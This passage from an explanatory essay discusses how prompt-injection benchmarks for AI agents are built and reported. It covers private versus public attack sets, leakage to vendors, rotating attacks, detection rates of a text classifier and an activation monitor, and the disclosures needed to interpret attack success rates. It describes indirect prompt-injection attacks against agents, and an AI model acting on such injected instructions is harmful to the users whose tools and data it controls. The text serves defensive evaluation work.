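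Gray Swan's organisers chose a private leaderboard for the ART benchmark, partly to prevent such fitting and partly to prevent misuse. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections? (2026)* describes a later contest whose organisers removed duplicates and sampled 2,679 successful attacks covering 41 types of harmful behaviour. They published the testing software and some attacks on open models, kept the other attack texts private, and offered to run the full test on request.

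Zhao and colleagues report that the small public subset of Gray Swan's attacks does not transfer to leading models, so it may be of little use for testing them. A private set can also be partly known to the companies whose models it tests. The organisers of the later contest gave each participating company the attacks on its own models and on open models. A company that trained on these would have seen part of the test, or similar attacks, while an outside developer would have seen almost nothing. Even without such an arrangement, testing a commercial model means sending the attacks to the company's servers, where it could record them.

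Secrecy also hides mistakes. Bhagwatkar and colleagues could find the missing bill in AgentDojo and the forced tool choices in Agent Security Bench because both benchmarks were public. A private test may contain similar faults, and only the people who built it or whose models it ranks can find them. Government institutes could do some of this checking, since the UK's and the US's already have the full data from the later contest.

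Replacing the test cases regularly limits how long any leak matters. New attacks can also change the results considerably, as Microsoft's second phase shows. The organisers had blocked close paraphrases of attacks that worked in the first phase, so participants needed new ones. The original text classifier caught 60.4% of the attacks that triggered the mail tool in the first phase but only 42.5% of those in the second, while a detector that monitors the model's internal activations improved from 76.1% to 89.6%. A comparison based on either phase alone would have missed that the change in attacks favoured one defence and hurt the other.

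Rotation makes it harder to compare scores over time. If attacks succeed 5% of the time against last year's agent and 3% against this year's, the newer agent may be safer or the newer attacks weaker. Organisers can separate the two by dating each version of the test, keeping some cases from one version to the next and rerunning older models on the new one. They can also publish cases when they retire them. If they release a checksum of the private set on the day of the test, outsiders can later confirm that the published cases are the ones the models faced. This delays outside checking by a year or so, and checking works less well for models that companies withdraw in the meantime.

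Private scenarios can also be combined with new attacks. VentureBeat reports that, for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic had professional testers attack 129 web environments that it had kept out of the model's training. This guards against fitting to both the setting and the payloads. But the result also depends on how skilled the testers were and how long they kept trying, which outsiders can judge only if the company discloses those details.

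### What to disclose about test data

Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* advises buyers to ask how many distinct techniques a vendor tested, how the agent fared against an attacker with hundreds of attempts, and how often it still finished its work. To interpret an attack success rate, a reader would also need to know:

- who wrote the attacks, when, and which models they had already beaten;
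- how many submissions, unique texts and techniques there were, and how the testers told one technique from another;
- how many scenarios the attacks covered, with the successes listed by scenario;
- how many attempts the attacker had, and whether it changed its approach between them;
- where the surrounding emails or pages came from, and what share of ordinary ones the defence flagged;
- who or what judged success, and how often people agreed with those verdicts;
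- who had access to the cases before the test, and whether any developer had trained on them or on an earlier version;
- the version and date of the test, and what had changed since the last one.

A company can publish all of this without releasing any payloads. The breakdown by scenario could reveal where an agent is weak, so a company might delay that part until it has fixed the weaknesses, or replace the scenarios' names with numbers. A numbered list would still show whether a 2% attack success rate came from a few scenarios or was spread across all of them.
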